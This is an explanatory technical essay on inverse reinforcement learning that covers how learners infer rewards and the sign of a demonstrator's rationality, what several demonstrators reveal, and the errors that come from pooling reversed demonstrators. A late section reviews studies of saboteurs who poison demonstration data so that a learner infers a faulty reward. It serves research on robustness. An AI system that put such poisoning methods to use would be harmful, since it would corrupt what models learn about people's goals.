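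Economists rely on similar assumptions, usually without discussing them. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) point out that someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if death were the only option. No choice could show otherwise, because the person might dislike having a choice at all. Kőszegi and Rabin are happy to reject this possibility on common sense grounds, and object only to the idea that the person's choices rule it out.

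They also show how much can be inferred from one such assumption. Suppose a person values money equally whichever way a coin lands. After three heads in a row, they turn down a bet paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails, but take one paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails. They evidently believe that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Again after three heads, they prefer four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since they expect tails, they are choosing four oranges over five apples, so they like oranges more. The direction of the reward seems obvious for money, so the money bets can be used to identify the mistaken belief, which can then be used to infer the less obvious preference for oranges. Rawat and Rust describe other research that uses the same strategy. When the reward is known, as when a server in a game gets 1 for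 winning and 0 for losing, the player's beliefs can be inferred from their behaviour.

Some readers of Armstrong's forum essay thought that a few obvious constraints would be enough to rule out the wrong reward functions. One, who had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab themselves, suggested discarding any reward function that favours the stabbing. Armstrong agreed that this would exclude many bad candidates, but said that vast numbers would remain and that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. His reply is good if the aim is to recover everything a person wants, but weaker if the aim is only to choose between R and -R, because one reliable fact about the person's preferences is enough for that.

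Finding a constraint that is always reliable is harder. Another suggestion was to require that people score much better than chance on their own reward function. But if human actions were making the future worse than random actions would, a machine using this rule would infer that people want the worse future. The constraint therefore fails for the anti-optimising demonstrators it would need to identify.

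### Regret as evidence

Armstrong's first proposed normative assumption was that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. The learner considers only a fully rational planner and its negation.

Unless the learner assumes that expressions of regret are sincere, it can't tell from these remarks which gift the person prefers. A rational person might just enjoy saying "I'm happy" after getting a sword. Once the learner takes the regret at face value, it can conclude that the person prefers the sword. That settles the direction of the reward for gifts, but not the sign of the planner, because an anti-rational person could also want the sword, try to lie about it, and end up telling the truth.

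To settle that, the learner can let the person influence which gift they get. A person who tries to get the sword and then says they are happy with it looks rational, while one who avoids it and then says they wanted it looks anti-rational. A planner could still be rational about gifts and anti-rational about speech, or the reverse, but such planners are more complex, so a preference for simplicity helps here. After enough consistent trials, the learner can conclude that the person is probably rational.

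The weak point is the assumption that regret is accurate. People warmly thank an elderly relative for a present they dislike, and one commenter imagined a "hyperregret disorder" whose sufferers regret every choice they make. Armstrong accepted that regret depends on context in complicated ways. A rule listing all the exceptions would itself be complex, so a preference for simple explanations would help much less. He suggested asking people whether their regret was genuine in a given situation, or looking for signs of regret in the brain and body, and a sequel extended the idea to other kinds of statement. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* explains that a later research agenda starts instead from simple comparisons people make in particular contexts and combines them into a single utility function.

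Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested something close to regret in the laboratory. They paid participants to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then gave them choices between lotteries that could break those rules. Participants could reconsider choices that conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, and many changed their choices to fit the rule. This is good evidence that people regard some of their choices as mistakes. But a consistent minimiser's choices already fit a preference ranking, so it might have nothing to revise.

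Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences that supposedly lie behind them. If people have no such hidden preferences, the reward a learner infers by correcting for their mistakes is partly a product of the correction.

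## What several demonstrators with one shared goal reveal

A learner can't tell from one person's behaviour whether they are acting for or against their own goal. If several people share a goal, the learner can compare them to find out which of them are acting in opposite directions.

### Two demonstrators who disagree

Suppose Ana picks option A over option B 88% of the time, while Ben picks B over A 88% of the time. If the options differ in value by 1, four explanations fit their choices.

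| Explanation | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Both want A, and Ben is reversed | wants A, β = 2 | wants A, β = -2 |
| Both want B, and Ana is reversed | wants B, β = -2 | wants B, β = 2 |
| They want different things and both choose well | wants A, β = 2 | wants B, β = 2 |
| They want different things and both are reversed | wants B, β = -2 | wants A, β = -2 |

Assuming that Ana and Ben share a goal rules out the last two rows, so one of them is anti-optimising. Neither person's choices could have shown this alone, and the data don't show which one it is. If Cleo shares their goal and also picks A 88% of the time, then either Ben alone is anti-optimising or Ana and Cleo both are.

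With a single pair of options, the learner can only assume that Ana and Ben share a goal. If Ben actually prefers B, the learner will treat either his taste or Ana's as a mistake.

### Comparing people across many features

Choices that involve several features can test whether the goal is shared. Suppose cafés differ in price, walking distance and coffee strength, and the reward is a weighted sum θ·f of these features. For person k, the log-odds of choosing one café over another are β_k θ·Δf, where Δf is the difference in features. Enough choices between varied cafés reveal the vector u_k = β_kθ, but not β_k and θ separately.

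| Person | Price | Distance | Strength | Multiple of Ana's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | -2 | -4 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | -3 | -½ |
| Cleo | -0.5 | -1 | 1.5 | ¼ |
| Dan | -2 | -4 | -6 | none |

If people share a goal, their vectors are all multiples of the same θ, so they point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. The vectors for Ana, Ben and Cleo meet this condition. Dan agrees with Ana about price and distance but prefers weak coffee, so no shared θ fits both of them.

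The multiples determine the relative signs and sizes of the coefficients. Ben's β is minus half of Ana's, and Cleo's is a quarter of Ana's. But Ana could have a β of 2 and like strong coffee, with θ = (-1, -2, 3), or have a β of -2 and dislike it, with θ = (1, 2, -3). As with a single demonstrator, multiplying every β_k by the same non-zero number, even a negative one, and dividing θ by that number leaves the vectors unchanged.

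The test's strength depends on the number of features. With K people and d features, the vectors contain Kd numbers, but a model with a shared goal has only K + d - 1 free parameters. This leaves (K - 1)(d - 1) ways for the data to contradict the assumption of a shared goal. Two people and ten features leave nine, but two people and one feature leave none, which is why Ana and Ben's choices between A and B could not test the assumption.

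Exact opposition is therefore weak evidence of a shared goal when there is only one feature, but strong evidence when there are many. Suppose Ben's tastes are unrelated to Ana's, so his vector is equally likely to point in any direction. With one feature, it points opposite to hers half the time. The chance that it points within 10 degrees of the opposite direction is 1 in 18 with two features, 1 in 132 with three, and about 1 in 50 million with ten.

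Real estimates also contain sampling error. Someone who chooses almost at random has a very short vector whose estimated direction is mostly noise, so a failed test is weak evidence about that person.

Rivals also pass the test, so passing it doesn't show that anyone is making a mistake. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs are exact opposites. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate such payoffs together with the players' temperature τ, the inverse of β. They set the scale by fixing the length of θ. In simulated games with 20 actions per player and 8 features, they recovered the features' relative weights accurately even when the assumed length was wrong by a factor of ten.

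Virk and colleagues' equations still hold if θ and τ both change sign. For example, two people trying to lose at noughts and crosses play exactly like two people trying to win a version in which three in a row loses. Virk and colleagues therefore fix the sign by requiring τ to be positive and specifying which player maximises the payoff.

Vectors can also fail the test when the goal is shared. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a person gives demonstrations, then gives more after being asked to focus on particular features. The learner assumes one reward for both sets but gives each feature its own coefficient, so the two vectors need not be parallel. If those coefficients could take any value, almost any set of vectors would be consistent with a shared goal. Dan, for example, could share Ana's goal but have a β of -2 for strength alone. The learner avoids this by fixing the coefficients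 for the second set in advance, with high values for the features in the request and low values for the rest.

### The theorem for comparisons

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a similar result for annotators without assuming that the reward is a sum of features. The reward R can be any function of a trajectory, which is a stretch of behaviour such as a short clip of a robot. Annotator k prefers clip x to clip y with probability σ(β_k(R(x) - R(y))), where σ is the logistic function. The theorem has two conditions:

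- Connected trajectories. Draw a line between two clips if an annotator with a non-zero coefficient has compared them. These lines must link every clip to every other, directly or through other clips.
- Overlapping annotators. Draw a line between two annotators if both have judged the same pair of clips and the clips differ in reward. These lines must link all the annotators with non-zero coefficients.

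The theorem states that if two explanations, (R, β) and (R′, β′), predict the same probability for every observed comparison, then R′ = aR + b and β′_k = β_k/a, where b is a constant and a is a non-zero number that is the same for all annotators. The proof has five steps.

1. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities require equal products: β_k(R(x) - R(y)) = β′_k(R′(x) - R′(y)).
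2. For any one annotator, every gap in R′ is therefore the corresponding gap in R multiplied by the same number, a_k = β_k/β′_k.
3. If Ana and Ben have judged the same pair, and its gap is not zero, that gap changes by the same factor for both of them. Their values of a_k must be equal, and the chain of overlaps extends this to every annotator.
4. A path of comparisons links each clip to a chosen reference clip. Adding up the gaps along the path gives R′ = aR + b for every clip.
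5. Conversely, any non-zero a and any b leave all the products in step 1 unchanged, so no comparison can narrow the possibilities further.

The remaining ambiguity is a scale, a constant and a sign. Fixing the size of the largest coefficient at 1 removes the scale and leaves a = 1 or a = -1.

Suppose Ana prefers clip P to clip Q 88% of the time. Ben prefers P to Q 27% of the time and Q to a third clip, S, 12% of the time. On the pair they share, Ana's log-odds are 2 and Ben's are -1, so his coefficient is -0.5 times hers. If hers is 2, P is better than Q by 1 and Q is better than S by 2. The learner can predict that Ana would choose Q over S 98% of the time, although she has never seen S. If her coefficient is -2, S is the best clip and P is the worst, but the prediction is still 98%.

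The theorem assumes that the demonstrators share a goal. When two people have only one pair in common, any two sets of log-odds fit that assumption, as with A and B. Each further pair that both people judge tests that assumption. If Ana compared Q with S and chose Q only 30% of the time, a common reward and one coefficient per person could not explain the results.

### When annotators never judge the same pair

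Suppose Ben compares only Q with S. The clips are still connected through Q, but Ben's coefficient can change sign while Ana's stays the same. If both coefficients are positive, P and S are better than Q; if only Ben's is negative, P is still better than Q but S is worse. Ten annotators linked in a chain like this have 1,024 possible patterns of signs instead of two.

A rule that relates the rewards of different clips can make up for the missing overlap. With the café features, Ana's and Ben's vectors are comparable even if the two have never judged the same cafés, as long as each has judged a varied enough set. A neural network also relates the rewards of different clips, but much less predictably. Hosseini and colleagues rely on one in their TriTrust algorithm, where simulated annotators judge separate sets of pairs. They note that their theorem doesn't cover this case, and that the shared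 network helps with fitting but doesn't guarantee identifiability.

### From comparisons to demonstrations

An annotator's choice depends on the reward of two finished trajectories, while a demonstrator's choice also depends on what they expect to do later. In the soft Bellman model, demonstrator k's policy satisfies

log π_k(a|s) = β_kR(s,a) + γE[W_k(s′)] - W_k(s), where W_k = β_kV_k.

The last two terms have the same form as reward shaping, so the policy determines β_kR only up to a shaping term, and the parallel test has to allow for this. If Ana and Ben act in the same environment with the same discount factor, the learner looks for a number c such that log π_Ana - c log π_Ben is a shaping term.

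The ratio β_Ana/β_Ben always works. If another number also worked, subtracting one expression from the other would show that log π_Ben was a shaping term. A zero reward would then explain Ben's policy, which is possible only if he chooses at random. So unless Ben chooses at random, demonstrations also determine the relative signs and sizes of the coefficients. Overlap is automatic if both demonstrators visit every state often enough to reveal their policies.

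Demonstrations still leave the reward less certain than comparisons do. Adding a shaping term to R changes no demonstrator's policy, whatever the sign of their β, so more demonstrators in the same environment would not remove that ambiguity.

The relative signs can also be recovered if demonstrators value each action as if they would choose well from then on. They all use the same Q*, so their log-odds between actions in each state are exactly proportional. The tolls that make one such demonstrator look like a maximiser of roughly opposite rewards work for all of them at once, so a single environment still doesn't determine the overall sign.

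### Experts who all choose well

Observing demonstrators in different circumstances can remove the shaping ambiguity. Cao and colleagues' result for two environments also applies to two experts with the same reward but different discount factors. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this result into a condition that a learner can check.

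Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward with one unknown value per state. Since both experts share the same reward, the two formulas must be equal for every state and action. With 18 states and 5 actions, this gives 90 linear equations in 36 unknowns. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so the equations can determine at most 35 independent quantities. If they determine all 35, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of environments of this size, and the equations determined all 35 quantities every time. The equations were also sufficient to recover the reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, whether the experts differed in how often their moves went astray or only in how heavily they discounted the future.

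The condition depends only on the environments and the discount factors, so it also holds if both experts are minimising. If Ana maximises and Ben minimises, a learner that assumes both are maximising will usually find that the 90 equations have no solution, which is a sign that something is wrong. Giving Ben a negative coefficient produces a solution, but giving Ana the negative coefficient instead produces one too, with the opposite reward.

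If part of the state changes regardless of what anyone does, as the weather does, no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. Four experts, each facing a different wind pattern, did not provide enough information to identify the reward, but they did provide enough to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns, and further experts added nothing.

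Restricting the reward to a few features can solve this problem. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with random productivity shocks, the equations determined only 552 of the 799 independent quantities needed. Once the learner assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and -1 exactly, with no unknown constant.

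These results also assume that the learner knows each expert's discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. One of its examples is taking patients off ventilators, which some doctors do faster than others. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward reproduces the experts' policies or exactly one does, up to a constant, and that reward may be wrong. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the assumed discount factors are correct.

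Yao and colleagues found that, with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors left any reward that fit the demonstrations. Adding experts is therefore a good way to expose a mistake about planning horizons, but it cannot expose the mistake of assuming the wrong sign for every expert's rationality coefficient. Other methods don't need an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), for example, uses several imperfect demonstrators to narrow down the set of feasible rewards.

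### When a negative weight is a real preference

A cook who keeps blocking a colleague's way to the stove may be going about a shared task badly, or may want the colleague to fail. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study the second possibility. Each agent i has an intrinsic reward r_i, which is what it wants for itself, and an altruism level λ_i. The reward it actually pursues is

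R_i = r_i + λ_i × (the average intrinsic reward of the others in its group).

At λ = 0 the agent ignores the others, and at λ = 1 it cares about their average reward as much as its own. At λ = -1 it values lowering that average as much as raising its own reward, and if every agent has λ = -1, the rewards add up to zero.

A negative β reverses everything an agent pursues, while a negative λ reverses only the part that concerns other people's rewards. A hostile cook still works towards their own reward, so changing their colleagues changes which other rewards they work against but leaves their own reward the same. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, the learner can determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. "Differently enough" is defined by a rank condition much like that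 of Rolland and colleagues, except that the agent's companions change instead of the environment. One extra agent is enough to form the groups.

The proof assumes that β is known, positive and the same for everyone. If its sign were unknown, reversing β and all the intrinsic rewards together would fit the demonstrations equally well. Each R_i would change sign, but the altruism levels λ_i would stay the same. A learner could therefore still tell that one cook is working against whatever another is working for, even if it couldn't tell whether the other cook wants that result.

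Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on random three-player games with 512 states and 5 actions. They formed four different groups of three from four agents, with altruism levels ranging from -5 to 5. Their best method first infers which policies are plausible, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to a Boltzmann agent's. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its error in estimating altruism was 0.024 with all four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. A simpler method that assumes exact Boltzmann play did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), but was less reliable in four-player games. Two existing methods scored 0.855 and 3.313, even though they were given the true β.

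A second experiment used a simulated kitchen in which two of three chefs work each shift. The chefs value cooking, delivering meals or both, and all are selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism levels between -0.25 and 0. After the learner had learned from 1,000 demonstrations, the researchers replaced one chef with an AI partner and set its altruism to levels from -8 to 8. They measured error by comparing how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025 when the learner had seen all three pairs of chefs and 0.330 when it had seen only one pair. With one of the existing methods, the error was 0.450, and raising the partner's altruism level did not help the chef and sometimes harmed it, because the method had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly.

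None of the simulated chefs had a negative β, but the model suggests a way to detect one because it assumes that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Suppose Ben keeps burning his food, and Cleo, who helps all the other cooks get what they are working for, keeps taking his pan off the heat. Her behaviour is evidence that Ben does not want burnt food and that his β has the opposite sign from the other cooks'. However, flipping the signs of every cook's β and intrinsic rewards, including Cleo's, would fit their behaviour equally well.

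## What goes wrong when the learner assumes everyone is pursuing the goal

Comparing demonstrators can show which of them act in opposite directions, but only if the learner records who gave each demonstration and allows β to be negative. Standard methods instead pool all the demonstrations and fit one reward with one positive β.

### Pooling demonstrators who disagree

Suppose again that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Three demonstrators have β = 2 and choose A 88% of the time, while a fourth has β = -2 and chooses A 12% of the time. If all four make the same number of choices, A's share of the pooled data is (3 × 88% + 12%) / 4 = 69%. A learner that assumes β = 2 for everyone estimates the difference in reward by dividing the log-odds of this share, 0.80, by 2. This gives 0.40, but the true difference is 1.

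With two demonstrators of each kind, A's share is 50% and the inferred difference between the options is zero. With one aligned demonstrator and three reversed ones, A's share is 31% and the inferred difference is -0.40, so the learner ranks B above A. The last two columns of the table show the reward a machine would earn by copying the pooled choices, and by always taking the option with the higher inferred reward.

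| Aligned, reversed | A's share | Inferred difference | Reward from copying | Reward from optimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 88% | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3, 1 | 69% | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 (coin toss) |
| 1, 3 | 31% | -0.40 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0, 4 | 12% | -1 | 0.12 | 0 |

More data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. With three reversed demonstrators out of four, its 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -0.61 to -0.19 after 100 choices, and from about -0.42 to -0.38 after 10,000. A learner that considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is, becomes certain even faster. Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 7.4, and each choice of A divides them by 7.4. After 31 choices of A and 69 of B, the odds that B is better are about 10³³ to 1.

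A reversed demonstrator distorts the inferred reward more than a random one. If one of ten demonstrators chooses at random, A's share falls from 88% to 84% and the inferred difference falls to 0.84. If that demonstrator is reversed instead, the share falls twice as far, to 80%, and the difference falls to 0.71.

Having skilled aligned demonstrators doesn't prevent the error. Suppose the three aligned demonstrators have β = 5, the reversed one has β = -5, and the learner assumes β = 5 for everyone. The group still picks A only 75% of the time, because the reversed demonstrator almost always picks B. Since β = 5 implies near-perfect choices unless the options are nearly equal, the learner infers a reward difference of only 0.22.

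The learner can get the direction wrong even when most demonstrators are aligned. Three aligned demonstrators with β = 0.4 choose A 60% of the time, and one reversed demonstrator with β = -5 almost never does. A's share of the choices is then 45%, so the learner infers that A is the worse option. Demonstrators have more influence on the result when they choose more consistently or supply more demonstrations.

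With more than two options, pooled data can show that the learner's model doesn't fit. If we add option C, worth -1, and return to three demonstrators at β = 2 and one at -2, the pooled data favour A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69% and A over C 74%. The first two shares each imply a reward difference of 0.40, so A should be better than C by 0.80, but the third share implies a difference of only 0.53.

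The learner could also explain the misfit without any reversed demonstrators. The shares would be exactly the same if all four people were aligned and each answered at random half the time. A learner that allows for random answers would then recover the true differences. But if three of the four demonstrators were reversed, the same learner would fit the shares equally well while inferring every difference with the wrong sign.

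### Copying the average and optimising the result

The copying column of the table illustrates a general result. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that when a maximum-entropy learner treats a mixed set of demonstrations as the work of one expert, the policy it recovers earns exactly the average of the demonstrators' rewards. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features and each demonstrator supplies the same number of demonstrations.

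The proof uses feature matching. A policy that matches the demonstrators' pooled features earns their average reward. This holds regardless of the sign of β, so the proof also covers reversed demonstrators, whom Beliaev and Pedarsani's model excludes.

However, people often learn a reward in order to do better than the demonstrators, so they optimise the learned reward instead of copying the policy. As the number of reversed demonstrators rises, the true reward earned by copying falls gradually, while the true reward earned by optimising drops all at once. If one of four demonstrators is reversed, the optimising machine always takes A and does better than all of them, but if three are reversed, it always takes B and does worse than all of them.

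Practical methods don't match features exactly, and their results can differ from the demonstrators' average. In one of Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiments, three simulated demonstrators with different random biases landed a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. The average demonstrator earned 46% of the best one's return, while IQ-Learn, a neural-network method trained on their pooled data, earned 68%. Pooling may have helped because the biases were unrelated and partly cancelled out. A reversal shared by most of the demonstrators would not cancel out in this way.

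Even unrelated biases can distort the recovered reward. In a grid with three rewarding corners, the simulated demonstrators happened to visit one corner too often, and the pooled learner overestimated its reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, which estimates a separate bias and β for each demonstrator, removed most of this distortion.

### A wrong size and a wrong sign

For a single demonstrator, a learner that assumes the wrong β recovers the true reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed one. If A is better than B by 1 and the learner assumes β = 2, it infers a difference of 0.5 from a demonstrator with β = 1 and a difference of 2 from one with β = 4. It picks A in both cases. If the demonstrator has β = -1, the learner infers a difference of -0.5 and picks B.

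*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) bounds the loss in performance when the true and assumed coefficients are both positive but differ. The learner chooses which environments to observe an expert in, so that the reward it infers will also work in others. The paper measures performance as reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random, so the scale of the reward matters as well as the ranking. The expert's shortfall on this measure is at most proportional to (ratio - 1)², where the ratio is the true coefficient divided by the assumed one.

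In the A/B example, a learner that assumes β = 2 and observes someone with β = 1 goes on to choose A 73% of the time instead of 88%, a loss of 0.04 on Villin and colleagues' measure. If it observes someone with β = -2, it chooses A 12% of the time, and the loss is 0.76. Their guarantee applies only when the rescaled reward is close to the true one, and a reversed reward normally isn't.

Villin and colleagues also show that the error due to limited data shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of observation, but the error due to the wrong coefficient remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

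### Why overestimating β does more harm

The size of β can affect which option a learner judges best, because learners usually have a few demonstrations and a prior over rewards, and β determines how strongly each demonstration counts against that prior. With unlimited data from one demonstrator and no other information, the size wouldn't matter, since a positive mismatch only rescales the reward.

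*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains the asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates with three propositions:

- If the demonstrator always makes the best choice, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards at any assumed β of zero or above. Underestimating a perfect demonstrator therefore doesn't rule out the truth.
- As the assumed β rises, the learner becomes more confident and concentrates its belief on fewer rewards.
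- If the demonstrator makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

For example, suppose a demonstrator picks B once by mistake. Under the true reward, a learner gives this choice a probability of 27% if it assumes β = 1, 12% if it assumes β = 2, and 0.7% if it assumes β = 5.

The first proposition depends on the sign of the assumed β. If the learner assumed a negative β for a perfect demonstrator, the reversed reward would fit the demonstrations at least as well as the true reward, and usually better.

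The experiments used grids of coloured squares, with 1,000 candidate reward functions and five pieces of feedback for each inference. When simulated people chose very noisily, a learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that first estimated β from feedback on known rewards. The learner that estimated β did almost as well as one given the true β.

The researchers then tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The sample is small, though the result agrees with the simulations.

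A wrong β can also lead a learner to request the wrong type of feedback. In simulations where people were equally reliable at every type, demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons were more informative at low β. In another simulation, people had β = 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. Assuming β = 1 for all three did harm largely because the learner chose less useful questions.

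In more recent tests in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the effect of a wrong β also depended on the amount of data. The researchers trained the learner with every assumed value of β on every kind of demonstrator, using 30 random seeds, and compared the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the best action. With little data, the learner did best when the researchers deliberately set its assumed β below the demonstrator's. With more demonstrations, the assumed β explained more of the variation in results.

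Underestimating the magnitude of β also slows down a learner that has the sign wrong. After 100 choices by someone with β = -2, the learner has seen about 76 more choices of B than of A. Each of these shifts the log-odds ten times as much if the learner assumes β = 2 as it does if the learner assumes β = 0.2. A learner that assumes 0.2 therefore needs ten times as many choices to become equally certain that B is better, but with enough data it reaches the same wrong conclusion.

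### The cost of optimising a reversed reward

Regret is the best available return minus the return actually received. Suppose there are 101 options, worth 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A demonstrator with β = -2 earns 0.34 on average, for a regret of 0.66. Choosing at random would give an average regret of 0.5.

A machine that copies this demonstrator also has a regret of 0.66. A machine that assumes a positive β and optimises the inferred reward chooses the option worth 0, so its regret is 1, the maximum. If it had assumed a negative β, the same data would have led it to the option worth 1.

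The machine does just as badly when the demonstrator only slightly favours worse options. Someone with β = -0.1 earns 0.49 on average, almost as much as a random chooser. But given enough data, a learner that assumes a positive β still ranks the options in reverse order, and the machine optimising that ranking still takes the option worth 0. Over 1,000 such decisions, the machine loses 1,000 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, while the demonstrator would lose about 510.

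A machine that has inferred the reward only up to its sign might choose a middle option to limit its worst-case regret. If it takes the option worth 0.7, its regret is 0.3 under the original reward. Under the reversed reward, the best option is the one originally worth 0, so its regret is 0.7. The option worth 0.5 gives a regret of 0.5 either way.

The two regrets always add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. For any policy π, they are

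(best return - π's return) + (π's return - worst return) = best return - worst return.

At least one of them must therefore be at least half the gap, whatever the machine does.

This is a simple case of the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann use. They say that for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. They credit the result to Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly treat a person's behaviour as a corrupted version of the best behaviour. Their set of possible rewards contains the negative of every reward in it, so applying the sum above to the reward with the largest gap between best and worst returns proves the bound.

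The bound concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean that machines should always choose the middle option. The demonstrator's choices can't make a machine 99% sure of the sign, but if it has other good grounds for that confidence, optimising gives an expected regret of 0.01 in the example, compared with 0.5 for the middle option. A cautious designer might still prefer the middle option if the worst outcome were catastrophic.

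### Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

Unlike a well-meaning demonstrator with a negative β, a saboteur can choose demonstrations to do as much damage as possible.

In *Generating Malicious Demonstration Policies to Exploit Vulnerabilities in IRL*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) studied an attacker who slips misleading demonstrations into the expert data before a maximum-entropy learner trains on them. Altering 10% of the demonstrations was enough to make the learner infer a faulty reward, and the resulting policy lost up to three times as much performance as it did with 10% random demonstrations added. In the example with ten demonstrators, plain reversal moved A's share twice as far as random choice did. A factor of three is plausible for a deliberate attacker, who can concentrate on the changes that most affect the inferred reward.

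In a related poster, Alipanah and Pant's *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (2025), making 10% of 1,000 demonstrations malicious lowered the average return by about 10 units, and allowing the attacker larger changes did more harm. When the attacker's features stayed close to the experts', the damage was smaller even if much of the data was malicious. Feature matching explains this, because an attacker who barely changes the average features has little effect on the inferred reward.

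Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, tested a different kind of learner, which knows how much each outcome is worth but not which action produces it. It starts with a list of 500 possible worlds, each with 50 actions, and sees the outcomes of an expert's choices but not the choices. It assumes the expert always takes the best action, updates its beliefs about which world it is in, and then acts for itself.

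The researchers compared two flawed experts. The mistaken expert sometimes took the best action and otherwise picked another at random. The adversarial expert sometimes supplied a genuine outcome and otherwise one from a false world chosen so that a learner who believed in it would take the worst action in the real world.

At worst, the learner did no better with the mistaken expert's data than without them. When the expert was right more often, the learner's average regret still fell to zero, but more slowly than with a perfect expert. With the adversarial expert's data, the learner did worse than with no expert when few of the outcomes were genuine, but it still reached zero regret when enough of them were.

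Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain the difference by considering what happens with unlimited data. The learner's belief settles on the world in which the best action would produce outcomes most like those the learner has seen. If most outcomes are genuine, this is the real world. Once the share of false outcomes passes a threshold that depends on the problem, it is the attacker's world, and the learner becomes confidently wrong and keeps losing reward at a steady rate. Pooled demonstrations have a similar threshold, where the inferred difference between A and B changes sign.

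In another experiment, the expert took the best action half the time and a random one otherwise. A learner that treated the expert as fully reliable had high regret throughout in worlds where a reliable expert would have been very informative. A learner that also estimated how the expert chose actions inferred that the data were unreliable and relied on its own experience. It could do this because it observed the outcomes of its own actions and had a known reward for each. An IRL learner has no known rewards, so it can't use its own experience to detect that it has inferred the opposite of the true reward.

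## Systematic errors that reverse only some choices

A demonstrator with a negative coefficient gets every choice backwards. Most human mistakes are narrower. Someone who handles money sensibly may still put off seeing a dentist for years. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random can predict this person's behaviour well and still infer the wrong values.

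### Paying for the gym and staying at home

Evans and colleagues model this kind of mistake with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. A larger k means more impatience. The usual discount factor γ shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, so the ranking of two plans doesn't change as they get closer. With hyperbolic discounting, the first step of delay shrinks the reward by the largest proportion, so a plan that looks good in advance can look bad when the time comes to carry it out.

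Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Joining has a reward of -1, exercising has a reward of -16, and the benefits, which arrive one step after the exercise, are worth 30. Going home is worth 0, and k is 1. The value of the plan changes along the way:

- Before joining, the whole plan is worth -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining beats going home.
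- At the gym, exercising is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1, so going home is better.

A naive person expects to follow the plan, so they join the gym and then go home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. A resolute person joins and exercises, even if they don't feel like it once they're there.

Suppose Mia is naive, and for ten months she pays for a membership but puts off exercising. A learner has to infer whether she wants to exercise, knowing that a month's membership costs her 1 and that going home is worth 0.

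A learner that assumes consistent discounting and random noise must treat one of Mia's two choices each month as a mistake. Either she values exercise and should have gone, or she doesn't and shouldn't have paid. At β = 2, the learner gives each month's behaviour a probability of at most 7% if she values exercise, but 12% if she hates it so much that she would never go. Each further month therefore raises the probability the learner assigns to her hating exercise. Allowing a lower β doesn't help, because the learner then treats her payments as coin tosses and still infers that she hates exercise.

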